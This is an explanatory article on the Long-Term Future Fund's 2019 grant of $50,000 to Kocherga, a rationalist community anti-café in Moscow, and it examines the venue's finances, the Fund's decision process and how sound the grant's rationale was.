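# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to Kocherga, Moscow's rationalist community centre

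## What was Kocherga, and why did it need money in 2019?

In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (the Fund), which uses pooled donations to make grants for reducing large risks to humanity's future, gave $50,000 to Vyacheslav Matyuhin. Matyuhin ran Kocherga, a Moscow venue that later closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists his project as "An offline community hub for rationalists and EAs".

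Rationalists, in this sense, are people who study and practise clearer thinking and who gather around LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion. Its founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many readers, especially in Russia, found the community through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), an online novel whose hero investigates magic as a scientist would. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US organisation, ran workshops on related ideas, where participants practised techniques for planning and making decisions. "EAs" are members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The two movements overlap heavily, but Kocherga was primarily a rationalist project. A local EA team of five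 or six people formed in 2016 but gradually stopped being active.

### From Yandex's offices to a basement

Moscow's rationalists were meeting by 2012, for a time in a Subway restaurant. Matyuhin (Slava to his friends and "berekuk" online) joined them in January 2013. He worked at Yandex, the Russian search company, and could offer a room in its offices. The LessWrong notice *Moscow* (2013) announced a meetup at the new address on 19 January, with reasoning exercises. Members were asked to bring problems to discuss.

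The bigger room helped the meetups grow. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, a long report to LessWrong's English-speaking readers, Matyuhin (2018) recalled 8 to 10 people at each meetup when he started and 30 to 40, occasionally 50, by the middle of 2014. Key members then left amid what he called "some drama", and the group's first serious attempt at a CFAR-style workshop collapsed. Around the same time, he and Pion Gaibaryan, a philosophy student and fellow member, began to plan a permanent home for the group. They found an affordable space by August 2015 and opened it to the public in September.

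The name Kocherga means "fireplace poker" and alludes to a quarrel at Cambridge in 1946, when Ludwig Wittgenstein is supposed to have brandished a poker at Karl Popper. Kocherga occupied four rooms in the semi-basement of an apartment building. The largest, the lecture room, held 20 people comfortably and 40 when crowded. The smallest had metal-halide lamps for light therapy during the Moscow winter.

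Matyuhin paid for the opening and most of the later losses with a stock-option bonus from Yandex worth between $50,000 and $100,000. He wrote that Kocherga could not have existed for its first three years without the bonus. He worked on Kocherga full-time from 2015.

### How an anti-café works

Kocherga was an anti-café, a kind of business that had caught on in Moscow a few years earlier. Customers pay for the time they spend there. The Moscow Times' *Anti-Cafes Develop As Outlets for Youth* (2013) reported that the bill at the city's anti-cafés did not depend on how much a customer ate or drank. In 2018 Kocherga charged 2.5 rubles a minute (about 4 US cents, or $2.40 an hour), which included tea, coffee, cookies, board games and most events. Regulars could buy a monthly pass for $40 to $80.

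The fee paid part of the rent and kept the rooms from filling up with people who only wanted a free desk. Matyuhin compared Kocherga with REACH, the Berkeley rationalists' community space, though he noted that he had never visited REACH or the Bay Area. Unlike REACH, Kocherga charged for entry and did not host overnight guests. Matyuhin feared that if it did, the neighbours might take it for an illegal hostel and get it evicted. Kocherga also had six or seven paid receptionists, who opened an order when a visitor arrived and closed it when the visitor left. This routine, standard in anti-cafés, gave him attendance data that a volunteer-run club would rarely have.

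### What people did there

By the summer of 2018, Kocherga was hosting 40 to 50 public events and receiving about 1,000 visits a month. Small events drew three to five people and large ones 20 to 30. Matyuhin could count at least 150 different visitors a month from club cards, but the total was unclear because the cards were optional. Some of those 150 had come to work on their laptops.

A typical week began on Monday with a "rationality dojo", or practice session, on premortems (imagining that a plan has failed and asking why), followed by a seminar on combinatorics. Tuesday was for street epistemology, in which people ask one another why they hold a belief and how confident they are in it. It was the best-attended regular event, drawing about 20 people a week, and Matyuhin thought newcomers found it more approachable than the Sequences. Wednesday had an outside speaker, followed by games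 that members had invented. *Games in Kocherga club* describes one of these, Fallacymania, in which players try to spot the logical fallacies in each other's arguments. Thursday's session was on nonviolent communication, Friday's reading club worked through the Sequences, and Saturday had a talk on cognitive reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by reinterpreting its cause. Topics at Sunday's LessWrong meetup included the Great Depression and rival theories of rational choice.

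Much of this ran without Matyuhin. Several people shared responsibility for the Sunday meetups, and someone else had taken over the dojos after he had led them for two years. A man who attended one of his trainings in nonviolent communication had since run weekly sessions for more than a year. Matyuhin had also written software that posted each event to three online services, which cut the administrative work per event from 20 or 30 minutes to about five.

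The venue was originally intended for the workshops. Kocherga ran its two-day course, or a three-week version of the same material, about 15 times from 2016 to August 2018. More than 150 people took it, in groups of 6 to 15. The first day covered goal factoring (listing an activity's goals and looking for better ways to achieve each one), the "inner simulator" (consulting one's gut expectation of how a plan will go), premortems and expected utility theory. The second day covered habits and inner conflict, including trigger-action plans of the form "when this happens, I will do that" and a method for reconciling two opposed inclinations. It also covered probability and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief based on evidence.

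Matyuhin and his colleagues had built the course mostly from published descriptions of CFAR's techniques and the underlying research. He got CFAR's own handbook from a former participant only in the winter before his report, and was pleased to find that it didn't contradict the course. However, he made this comparison himself and had never attended a CFAR workshop. He reported no measurements of the course's effect on the people who took it. He saw no significant drop in sales after doubling the price from $160 to $320 in 2018, which is some evidence that they valued it.

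### The accounts in 2018

Matyuhin published a breakdown of an average month.

| Item | US dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Rent | 3,500 |
| Salaries (receptionists and one full-time manager) | 1,700 |
| Matyuhin's own living costs | 1,000 |
| Taxes | 900 |
| Cookies, coffee, tea and other supplies | 800 |
| Repairs and purchases | 500 |
| Cleaning | 300 |
| **Total expenses** | **8,700** |
| Charges for time | 5,000–5,500 |
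| Workshops and other training | 1,500–3,500 |
| **Total revenue** | **6,000–9,000** |

These are estimates. The low ends of the two revenue lines add up to $6,500 rather than $6,000, and Matyuhin was 80% confident that expenses were between $7,500 and $10,000. He drew no salary. As a sole proprietor, he was liable for Kocherga's debts with everything he owned, which he said wasn't much.

Kocherga had been losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month. Over three years, losses at that rate come to between $36,000 and $108,000, which is about the size of the Yandex bonus. A crowdfunding campaign in 2017 had brought in another $7,000. The losses were shrinking. A year earlier, losing $1,500 had been normal for a month, but by August 2018 Matyuhin considered that a bad month. July 2018 had been the best month yet for time charges. But the savings were nearly gone. In his report, Matyuhin estimated that Kocherga's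 money would last "maaaybe" two to three months, and he wrote that at some points in the month there was no money at all.

Time charges of $5,000 to $5,500 on about 1,000 visits come to a little over $5 a visit. At that rate, Kocherga needed roughly 200 to 600 more visits a month, or 7 to 20 a day, to cover a monthly loss of $1,000 to $3,000. Workshops mattered just as much, since one with ten people paying full price brought in $3,200, which could decide whether the month ended in a loss. So his belief that positive cash flow was a few months away was not absurd. But he had believed the same thing in each of the two previous years, and he told his readers that he no longer trusted his own forecasts about it.

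The building made it harder for Kocherga to attract the visitors it needed. The air conditioning was barely tolerable and got worse as the rooms filled, so busy days put off some people who might have come back. An upgrade would have cost about $5,000. The lease ran from year to year, and the landlord was trying to sell.

### Why he would not run a more ordinary anti-café

Matyuhin thought anti-cafés earn little even when they do well. He estimated that an ordinary café takes $10 to $20 from a customer who stays for an hour or two, or about $10 an hour, while an anti-café takes $2 to $2.50 an hour. Both compete for the same premises, and rents settle at a level where only some businesses can stay profitable. Gaibaryan had reached a similar view early on. In an undated interview, HSE University's *Pion Gaybaryan on Philosophy and Success*, she called Kocherga "an anti-business". Kocherga then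 charged 2 rubles a minute and had costs of about 300,000 rubles, which she estimated took 50 visitors a day to cover. In 2018, when its price and costs were both higher, it had about 33 visitors a day.

Matyuhin thought some competitors survived by cutting prices and filling their rooms with high-school students who came for board games and video consoles, a crowd he did not want. Friends told him dozens of times to add art, history, public speaking or music to attract more people. He always gave much the same answer, that popular topics would turn Kocherga into a typical anti-café and that the right people recognised the place by its unusual programme. He wanted a fixed rule because he thought one-off exceptions would gradually erode the programme, and he accepted that this meant fewer visitors and less income. Even so, Kocherga owned two PlayStations by 2018, after holding out against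 game consoles for a long time.

The losses therefore came partly from the business model and partly from Kocherga's choice to hold out for a particular kind of visitor rather than fill its rooms with anyone. Matyuhin did not blame the economics of anti-cafés for most of the shortfall, because Kocherga was nowhere near full and Moscow still had plenty of suitable people to reach. He thought he and his team could have worked harder and built the community faster. A donor would, in effect, be paying for Kocherga to stay selective, and whether that was worthwhile depended on how much one valued the community that the narrower programme attracted.

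### The appeal of August 2018

The report of August 2018 was also an appeal for donations, and Matyuhin opened a page on Patreon, a service for regular contributions, on the same day. He set out what different sums would do:

- $1,000 a month would significantly improve Kocherga's chances of staying open.
- $2,000 a month would make survival close to certain, unless the landlord evicted Kocherga or sold to someone who did. It would also pay for another full-time employee, or for a part-time one and some renovation.
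- $3,000 a month or more would let him look for better premises within a few months, or consider a mortgage on the existing ones.

He added that a single gift of $250,000 would buy the basement outright, and that he would need at least $100,000 to seriously consider a mortgage. All of these figures excluded Patreon's fees and a 6% Russian tax.

His first reason for giving was that Kocherga was short of money, not people. With no cash in reserve, he could not pay capable members who would have liked to work there, and he spent his own time on errands he would rather have delegated. In the comments he made an exception for effective altruism in Russia, which he thought needed an enthusiastic organiser with ten hours a week to spare more than it needed money. His second reason was that rent, wages and taxes were much lower in Moscow than in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York, so a dollar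 went further. He also argued that many people would lose something they valued if Kocherga closed. Members had met partners there, changed careers and found jobs.

Matyuhin's last reason was that Kocherga probably helped the wider movement beyond Moscow, by drawing in people who went on to join effective altruism, work on AI safety or move to the United States. A funder concerned with humanity's long-term future would care about this reason most, but it was also the least supported, since Matyuhin gave no examples and said that the effect was hard to measure.

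He also hoped that within a few years Kocherga would have 8 to 10 instructors, 300 to 500 students a year, and sister venues in other Russian cities.

LessWrong readers responded warmly to the report but pledged little money. The pledges with stated amounts were $20 a month, $30 a month and $50. Several people urged him to apply to effective altruist funders, and he agreed it was worth trying, although Kocherga was not a registered non-profit.

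Matyuhin also had some hope for the autumn, when Kocherga was to be the main Moscow collection point for a printed Russian edition of HPMOR. A crowdfunding campaign for the edition had already raised $70,000. By February 2019 the staff had handed out around 5,000 copies to some 3,000 people, with a leaflet about Kocherga in every set. That month Matyuhin posted an English translation of the leaflet on LessWrong, adding a note that Kocherga was "still financially troubled" and that he would be grateful for support on Patreon.

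## What did the Fund pay for, and how was the decision made?

Before turning to the Fund, Matyuhin tried two other sources of effective altruist (EA) money, both run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). A reader had suggested one of them, the Community Building Grants, in the comments under *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, but doubted that a group focused on rationality rather than EA would qualify.

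Matyuhin applied to CEA for a Community Building Grant in December 2018, outside the regular funding round, and CEA warned him that this meant a higher bar. It turned him down and asked him to reapply. The next round came in February 2019 with a cap of $150,000, but he did not apply because a separate team, EA Russia, might need the same money. He had also applied to the EA Meta Fund, which paid for work on building the EA movement and which he thought was the closest match for Kocherga. The fund replied that it was not interested for now and that he should apply for a Community Building Grant, the programme he was leaving to EA Russia.

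A commenter on the leaflet Matyuhin posted on LessWrong that month told him to apply to the Fund, but did not know what "the other fund members" would think. This was apparently Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and was one of the Fund's managers. Matyuhin was surprised, because he had assumed the Fund was not relevant to Kocherga. A reader of the 2018 report had already pledged $20 a month and offered to help with fundraising, and a reply that agreed with "Oli" suggests that this was Habryka too.

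The Fund had taken applications for about a month when it received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, equal to four-fifths of what the round paid out. It then reopened applications for another two weeks. Without that donation, Matyuhin would probably have had to wait until the summer.

### How the managers chose

Five unpaid managers sorted through almost 100 applications. Habryka explained how in a comment on the recommendations that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

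The managers and two advisers, Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer, first scored each application from −5 to +5 in a spreadsheet. They scored mostly independently and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. Then they met by video to discuss every application that at least one person liked, and agreed who would interview applicants or contact referees. Between meetings, Habryka discussed the harder cases with individual colleagues, including general disagreements such as how much money should go to individuals. People changed their scores as they learned more. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3. With seven people scoring, the highest possible total was 35, so an application could succeed even if several scorers were indifferent or some opposed it.

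Some managers still thought the system leaned too far towards consensus. Habryka agreed that it favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting. Late in the review they tried a different method, in which each manager listed grants for 15% of the budget and for 45% of it. Grants on the 15% list went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The managers then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. If all five had filled their 15% lists with different projects, those lists would have used three-quarters of the budget.

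Under the second method, one manager's enthusiasm could be enough to get a project through. Habryka's 15% share of the money recommended in the round would have been about $138,000, more than enough to cover Kocherga's $50,000. He wrote the public case for the grant, as the manager keenest on a project usually did. But he also wrote up 14 of the other 22 recommendations, and his 15 together came to $649,000, or 70% of the total, so his share could not have covered them all.

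Switching to the second method, which the managers used for the final list, added only one grant and removed another. Kocherga therefore very probably passed under the scoring system too, with more than one supporter.

Time was the main constraint. Habryka often turned down plans that seemed good because he didn't have time to assess the applicant. Another commenter complained that this favoured people who knew the managers. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he counted among his write-ups, but he accepted that referrals from people the managers trusted mattered a good deal, as did a record of good judgement in public discussions on LessWrong and the EA Forum. An applicant in Moscow was poorly placed to get such referrals but could easily take part in online discussions, and Matyuhin's long report on LessWrong helped a manager on another continent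 assess him.

Habryka thought the project was a slightly better fit for the EA Meta Fund, and wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund made the grant because the Meta Fund had decided not to. The two funds sometimes divided grants between them, and in the same round they split the cost of a Harvard postdoc for the psychologist Lucius Caviola, whose research concerned both effective altruism and the long-term future.

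### From 23 recommendations to 21 grants

The managers could only recommend grants. CEA then checked whether each grant was compatible with its charitable objectives and whether it could practically make the payment. When Habryka published the 23 recommendations, worth $923,150, on 23 April 2019, they all still had to pass these checks. He guessed that one or two would fail for logistical reasons.

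Two did drop out, which brought the round down to 21 grants worth $875,150:

- **Lauren Lee, $20,000**, for work on preventing burnout among people in EA and in research on existential risk. The request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the following round, but CEA considered it outside the Fund's historical scope. A private donor paid instead.
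- **Mikhail Yagudin, $28,000**, to give printed copies of HPMOR to participants in two mathematics competitions. A private donor paid before CEA had reached a decision.

Yagudin's $28,000 project came from EA Russia, and none of the money was for Kocherga. The two groups' projects are easy to confuse because Kocherga had just handed out thousands of copies of the same book in Moscow. EA Russia had oral agreements with the organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg to give the books as prizes to 650 people, at a cost of about $43 per person.

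Yagudin's grant also drew much more criticism than Kocherga's. After more than 180 comments on the EA Forum, one reader listed the four recommendations, worth $138,000 in all, that several people had objected to. The list included Yagudin's but not Kocherga's.

CEA's checks cleared Matyuhin's grant for the full $50,000, even though Kocherga was a sole proprietorship, not a registered charity. The Fund's official report gives 21 March 2019 as the payout date for the whole round, but the grantees cannot have received their money then, because every grant was still pending a month later.

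### What Matyuhin proposed

The application emphasised effective altruism much more than the 2018 report had. Matyuhin described Kocherga as a hub "for rationalists and EAs" and wanted it to become a model for new local EA communities around the world. In 2018 he had hoped for sister venues in other Russian cities.

His argument rested on three assumptions. The first was that EA groups find it hard to grow from holding a monthly meetup into much larger communities, which he thought were significantly more productive and important. The second was that a systematic way of making this transition would add a lot of value to the global EA movement and, through the movement, to humanity's long-term future. The third was that the transition takes a lot of organisational and technical infrastructure.

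Kocherga was good evidence for the last of these assumptions, since its busy programme relied on paid staff and Matyuhin's own software. The second assumption mattered more because it connected a Moscow community centre to the Fund's purpose, but Kocherga's record had little bearing on it. Nobody had yet copied the model, and Moscow's EA team had faded away.

Matyuhin saw one danger in growth, "goodharting". The term comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. A group that aimed only at size could end up with many members who called themselves effective altruists without sharing the movement's virtues.

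He had three plans for the project:

1. Add two people to the team.
2. Carry out a new community-building strategy. This meant new kinds of events and a process for starting working groups, along with a website where members could announce private meetups or find partners for coaching and mutual support.
3. Improve the rationality workshops and run them on a larger scale. He wanted them to attract new members, keep standards of reasoning high and make existing members more productive.

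These plans all depended on covering Kocherga's current expenses "until we become profitable on our own". The published excerpts from the application include no budget, timetable or target that a donor could later use to judge whether the plans had worked, and the Fund did not add any. Habryka wrote that his hopes for how a grantee would use the money were not conditions, and that the only restriction, apart from CEA's legal ones, was to spend it on the proposed project "in some fashion". Running costs such as rent and refreshments would have qualified. In practice the Fund was paying for Kocherga to stay open, and trusting Matyuhin to decide how much he could afford to spend on growth.

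### How far $50,000 would go

At the spending rate Matyuhin reported in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, the grant would have paid all of Kocherga's bills for less than six months. But Kocherga also earned money from customers, so the grant only needed to cover the gap between that income and its expenses.

| What the grant covers | Cost per month | How long $50,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All expenses | $8,700 | 5.7 months |
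| Losses only, at the high end | $3,000 | 17 months |
| Losses only, at the low end | $1,000 | 50 months |
| Losses plus two new staff at $1,000 each | $3,000–$5,000 | 10–17 months |

The last row assumes that each new employee would cost as much as Matyuhin allowed for his own living expenses. This may be too high, since in 2018 he paid several receptionists and a full-time manager a total of $1,700 a month. If each new employee cost $500 a month, the money would last 12 to 25 months. These estimates leave out any extra revenue the new staff brought in, which was partly the point of hiring them.

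The losses were also shrinking, and by August 2018 Matyuhin considered a loss of $500 a month acceptable. But the accounts were eight months old when the Fund announced its recommendations, and Kocherga was still in financial trouble. If the grant was subject to the 6% Russian tax that Matyuhin had warned donors about, $3,000 of it would have gone to the state.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that Kocherga had enough money for one to two years if he hired as planned, up from two or three months in 2018. The grant also equalled 25 months of the $2,000 a month that he had thought would make survival close to certain. It was too small to solve the problem of the building, so Kocherga would still depend on its landlord.

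The $50,000 grant was 5.7% of the round's total. The median grant was $30,000, and only CFAR, the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen received more than Matyuhin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI safety, also received $50,000, though Habryka explained that its grant was so small because its finances were already solid.

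The Fund seems to have made no second grant to Kocherga. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) reports a total of $415,697 for that round, less than half the April 2019 total, so any renewal later that year would have had to come from a smaller sum. The Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists neither Matyuhin nor Kocherga among the recipients of that round's 13 grants, which were worth just over $488,000 in total.

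## Why did the Fund back a Russian-language community, and were the reasons sound?

In the rationale that the Long-Term Future Fund published with the round, Habryka wrote that he had tried to give his actual reasons for his decisions, even when another argument was easier to defend, and to include his biggest hesitations. His case for Kocherga was based partly on what Russian rationalists had already achieved and partly on what closer contact with them might bring.

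### The community's record

The size of the Russian community surprised Habryka. He took it as a sign that some of its organisers were competent and that there was room to build further. He cited as evidence the Russian translations of the Sequences and HPMOR, a crowdfunding campaign to distribute more than 7,000 printed copies of the novel, and Kocherga, whose events drew roughly 100 people a week.

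Matyuhin's figures in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* support the claim about size. In August 2018 the Russian LessWrong chat had more than 1,500 registered members, though only 150 were active in a given week and 50 posted. Volunteers had put a few hundred translated posts on LessWrong.ru, which drew 800 visitors a day, and a page on the social network VK had 13,000 followers. Saint Petersburg and Yekaterinburg had regular meetups. The figure of 100 a week is also plausible, since Kocherga held about ten events a week and would have needed an average of ten people at each.

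It is less clear how much of this counted in Kocherga's favour. Habryka credited the achievements to the Russian community as a whole, but the money went to the team running one venue. Volunteers had done the translating, and Matyuhin described Kocherga as the main Moscow pick-up point for the books, not as the organiser of the campaign. The number of books also overstated the number of rationalists. In *Kocherga's leaflet* (2019), Matyuhin wrote that most of the 3,000 people who collected copies knew the novel but not much about LessWrong or EA. Habryka still had reason to value them as potential recruits. When he defended Yagudin's book project, he wrote that a substantial number of the top people in his own community, including some of the Fund's managers, had come to it through HPMOR.

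Habryka relied on Matyuhin's 2018 report to judge Kocherga's culture, and concluded that the team ran events well, had good relations with other local intellectual groups and valued careful thinking. The relations with other groups were easy to document, since Kocherga had hosted a critical-thinking conference and lectures by most of Moscow's well-known popular-science speakers. Careful thinking is harder to establish from an organiser's own account, but Matyuhin had refused to add more popular events while his savings were running out. That choice cost him income, so it is better evidence of his priorities than anything he wrote about them.

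The workshops fitted Habryka's standards less well. In his comments on CFAR in the same round, he wrote that he cared most about how it affected people's reasoning, and worried that its staff were becoming more interested in personal productivity. Much of Kocherga's two-day course dealt with goals, habits and inner conflict, though it also taught probability. The reading club and street epistemology sessions were closer to what he wanted.

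### "Financially self-sustaining"

Habryka was wrong to call Kocherga a "financially self-sustaining anti-cafe" and to write that it had been largely self-sufficient for four years. It had been open for only three years and seven months. The report he was summarising described monthly losses, which Matyuhin had covered mostly from his own savings. The application, which the Fund printed directly above Habryka's comments, was for help with current expenses until Kocherga became profitable.

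"Largely self-sufficient" is easier to defend. On Matyuhin's figures, customers covered between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the costs. Kocherga had also lasted three years with little outside money because its founder paid the difference, so "self-funded" would have been accurate. But Habryka also read the report as showing steady increases in "available funding", although the largest source of that funding was a bonus that had almost run out.

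Habryka probably knew that Kocherga was short of money. He appears to be the commenter who replied to a note about its financial trouble by telling Matyuhin to apply to the Fund. In his summary, he may have meant only that the venue covered most of its own costs. But a donor reading it could easily think that the $50,000 would pay for an expansion, and that Kocherga could support itself afterwards.

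The mistake matters most for the argument that the team was competent. Habryka praised it for preserving its culture while staying financially sustainable, but it was not financially sustainable. The mistake does not affect the evidence from the translations, the book campaign and the quality of the events, or his strategic reasons.

In one respect, Kocherga's losses made a stronger case for the grant than the mistaken belief that it covered its costs. A grant to a venue that covers its costs adds some activity, while a grant to one that is about to close may save everything it does. Habryka reasoned this way elsewhere in the round. He kept MIRI's grant small because its finances were solid, and he recommended $150,000 for CFAR partly because it might otherwise have had to lay off many of its staff. The same reasoning would have made the Kocherga grant look more urgent if he had applied it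 to the centre's real accounts. It would also have raised the question, which he did not discuss, of who would cover the losses once the $50,000 was spent.

### Opportunities in Russia and a flow of talent abroad

Habryka's first strategic reason was that an active Russian community could take up opportunities open only to people in Russia or Russian speakers. He thought this applied particularly to policy work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and other global catastrophic risks. He added that he felt confused about policy work and found it hard to evaluate.

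Little in the public record connected Kocherga with policy. The typical week that Matyuhin described in 2018 included no policy events, and he named Alexey Ivanov, an organiser in Saint Petersburg, as the person running meetups on AI safety. Habryka was also lukewarm about policy work in general. He told the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that had applied to the same round, that he was "not super excited about reaching out to policy makers" at that stage. His argument therefore supports having some organised group in Russia in case an opportunity appears, but gives no reason to think that Kocherga had found one.

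The other strategic reason was Habryka's hope that the grant would strengthen the flow of people and ideas between the Russian community and the groups already working on the long-term future. He expected "the vast majority of intellectual progress" in the fields he felt able to judge to happen in the English-speaking world. On that view, a Russian community matters mainly for the talent it sends to those groups.

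Matyuhin recalled that the members of Moscow's EA team who cared most about AI safety mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI or somewhere similar. But his application did not offer to help them leave; the staff, events and workshops he proposed would all serve people in Moscow.

Matyuhin had made some attempts to reach the English-speaking community. He had applied to attend a CFAR workshop in Prague and hoped to write more for LessWrong, though he found writing in English slow. By February 2019 he was calling the effort to build a reputation on LessWrong and the EA Forum "a costly strategy", and was unsure it would help either Kocherga or the international community. Matyuhin had not proposed what Habryka was hoping for, and was not sure it was worth the effort.

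### Habryka's doubts

Habryka had "slightly conflicted feelings" about Kocherga's move towards effective altruism (EA). In the past, his enthusiasm for a community group had depended heavily on how much it did to improve its members' judgement. He thought some local and student groups had lost this focus when they took on an EA identity, and he feared the same for Kocherga. But he thought its organisers had shown good judgement on the matter, which addressed many of his concerns.

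Funders were partly responsible for this risk. Matyuhin had been seeking money from EA movement-building programmes, so he had a financial reason to present a rationalist club as an EA hub, and perhaps to turn it into one. Moscow's EA team had already disagreed about a related question, with some members arguing that people need not be hardcore rationalists to do useful work.

Habryka returned to the problem four years later in *April 2023*, the Fund's report on its grants since January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Commenting on a $22,000 grant to support meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, he pointed out that many such groups do not aim to do as much good as possible, and he thought that pressure from EA funders to do so would probably be harmful. The organisers would be taking money to produce talent for the funders' priorities, while the members came to learn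 interesting things and meet similar people. He thought this mismatch could encourage deception and stop healthy local groups from forming. He went ahead without resolving the question because the grant was small. The same objection applies to the Kocherga grant, because Habryka hoped the centre would produce talent, while people went there to discuss their beliefs and play games.

He also had doubts because he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community. He expected that the language barrier explained much of this, and he was unsure how to count good ideas that never reached the projects he cared about most.

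How serious this is depends on what the grant was for. An American funder could easily have missed Kocherga's successes if its value lay in its effect on Russians, or in opportunities inside Russia. The language barrier is a poor explanation if the value lay in the people and ideas Kocherga sent abroad, because success would have meant getting past it. Moscow's rationalists had been meeting since at least 2012, and Habryka worked on the website where their ideas were most likely to appear in English. He could have missed people who moved abroad without mentioning the Moscow group, but the fact that he hadn't heard of anyone is some evidence against the talent argument.

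Habryka wrote that he was confident in this grant, but that he would want to talk further with the organisers and learn more about the Russian communities before making more like it. He set a similar condition on renewing a $25,000 grant to AI Safety Camp, a research programme then preparing an event near Madrid. He was not sure he had seen significant results from the camp either, and thought this might be because he was less connected to Europe than before. Language was therefore only part of why distant groups were hard to judge.

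Making a modest grant first and learning from it later can be sensible. In his comments on MIRI, Habryka noted that if funders need years to judge an organisation's impact, they have a reason to support a broad range of organisations and gather information. This only works if someone looks at the results. When a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's recommendations on the EA Forum asked about follow-up, Habryka answered that the managers did not have time for it, and that he expected to evaluate past grants when the same people applied again. A grantee who never reapplied could therefore go unreviewed.

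### Funding what the EA Meta Fund had declined

Another reader asked why this fund, and not the EA Meta Fund, should pay for copies of HPMOR. Habryka's answer also explains how Kocherga could qualify. Because the long-term future is hard to influence directly, he expected many good projects to work indirectly, by introducing people to the community or by building institutions that improve decisions. He thought the managers should check with the Meta Fund to avoid duplicate grants and share any concerns. They should then feel free to support a project the Meta Fund was not covering, if it was worth the money from the perspective of the long-term future.

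A third reader suggested that one fund handle movement-building for the long-term future and the other handle all remaining movement-building. Habryka preferred to have independent funders look at the same applications, since a single body would miss many good opportunities.

This arrangement protects applicants from one committee's blind spots. But when any of several funders can approve a project, the most optimistic one decides, and a flawed project gets several chances. Habryka's safeguard was for funders to tell each other about possible harms. Neither he nor Matyuhin gave the Meta Fund's reasons for rejecting Kocherga, so an outsider could not tell whether it had found a fault or preferred other projects. Habryka's rule also required a project to benefit the long-term future. The case that Kocherga would do so rested mainly on policy opportunities and the flow of talent, where his evidence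 was weakest.

### How readers reacted

None of the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's post mention Kocherga, although the thread was long and often hostile. One critic questioned 11 of the 23 recommendations, including CFAR, the copies of HPMOR and Robert Miles's videos about AI safety, but not Kocherga. The reader who listed the four disputed grants also estimated that 20 of the recommendations, all except those to CFAR, MIRI and the AI research organisation Ought, were for projects that individual donors and larger funders would otherwise have missed. Those 20 include Kocherga, although two EA funding programmes had already considered and rejected it.

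The closest thing to praise came from a commenter who was pleased with the "geographic spread" of the grants and complained that organisations had a history of setting a lower bar for people in the San Francisco Bay Area. That complaint could not apply to a grant to Moscow. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence in Kocherga's favour, because few readers of an English-language forum could have checked what went on at the centre.

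### Should funders support communities outside English?

The simplest argument for backing a Russian-language community is cost. In the same round, the Fund put $50,000 towards a two-year postdoc for one researcher at Harvard. The same sum could keep a venue with 1,000 visits a month open for a year or more. Habryka was open to saving money by funding work in cheaper places. In the forum thread he said he would probably favour a year's funding for the EA Hotel, which housed people working on EA projects in Blackpool, in the north of England, for about $7,500 per person a year. But he also worried that its residents could become isolated and come into conflict with the wider movement. A group working in another language might run a greater risk of isolation. A low cost per visit is also good value only if the visits lead to something the funder values.

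Matyuhin also argued that many people would lose something valuable if Kocherga closed. Moscow's rationalists had met for years in a restaurant and an office before it opened, so the community could probably have survived without Kocherga's basement, but it could hardly have held 40 to 50 events a month. The loss would have fallen mainly on the members, so a fund for the long-term future needed a further reason to pay to prevent it.

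The hope that Kocherga would become a model for other cities could have been a reason for the grant. Saint Petersburg and Yekaterinburg already had groups that might have copied it, and Matyuhin had written instructions and software they could use. But the model combined a type of café popular in Russia with a founder who had paid for its losses himself. Other cities would have needed a similar donor, at least until someone showed that such a venue could cover its costs.

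However, funders struggle to judge work they cannot read. None of the Fund's five managers was based in Russia, and Habryka knew about Kocherga largely from what its founder had written in English. The difficulty remained when Sempere (2021) reviewed the Fund's earlier grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He called Kocherga "difficult to evaluate for a non-Russian" and relied on Matyuhin's own account. He found very little information about six of the 23 grants he rated, and those six made up 36% of the money. Kocherga was not among them, because Matyuhin had answered his questions in some detail. A grantee who reports in English can remove part of the barrier, but the funder then depends on that person's honesty and judgement.

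Another objection is that the people a funder most wants to reach may already read English. In *tapatakt's shortform*, the LessWrong user tapatakt asked for advice on writing about AI safety for Russian speakers. Someone who had translated the Sequences into Slovak warned that there might be very few people, or none, who could debate AI safety meaningfully but had trouble reading English. The handful of Slovaks who had come to a LessWrong meetup had all found the community online without reading the translation. The translator added that this was not an argument against translating as such.

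The Slovak example is a poor guide to how many people a Russian translation might reach, given the thousands who wanted HPMOR on paper. It is more relevant to Habryka's hopes, because anyone likely to join an English-speaking research group would need good English anyway and might have found LessWrong without Kocherga's help. Kocherga could still have helped such people by giving them friends, practice and encouragement, which a website does less well.

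Habryka's and Matyuhin's aims also conflicted over emigration. Habryka wanted talent to flow from Russia to existing groups abroad, while Matyuhin wanted a large, productive community in Moscow that other cities could imitate. If the most capable members left, Habryka's aim would be met at the expense of Matyuhin's. Policy work inside Russia would also require some of them to stay.

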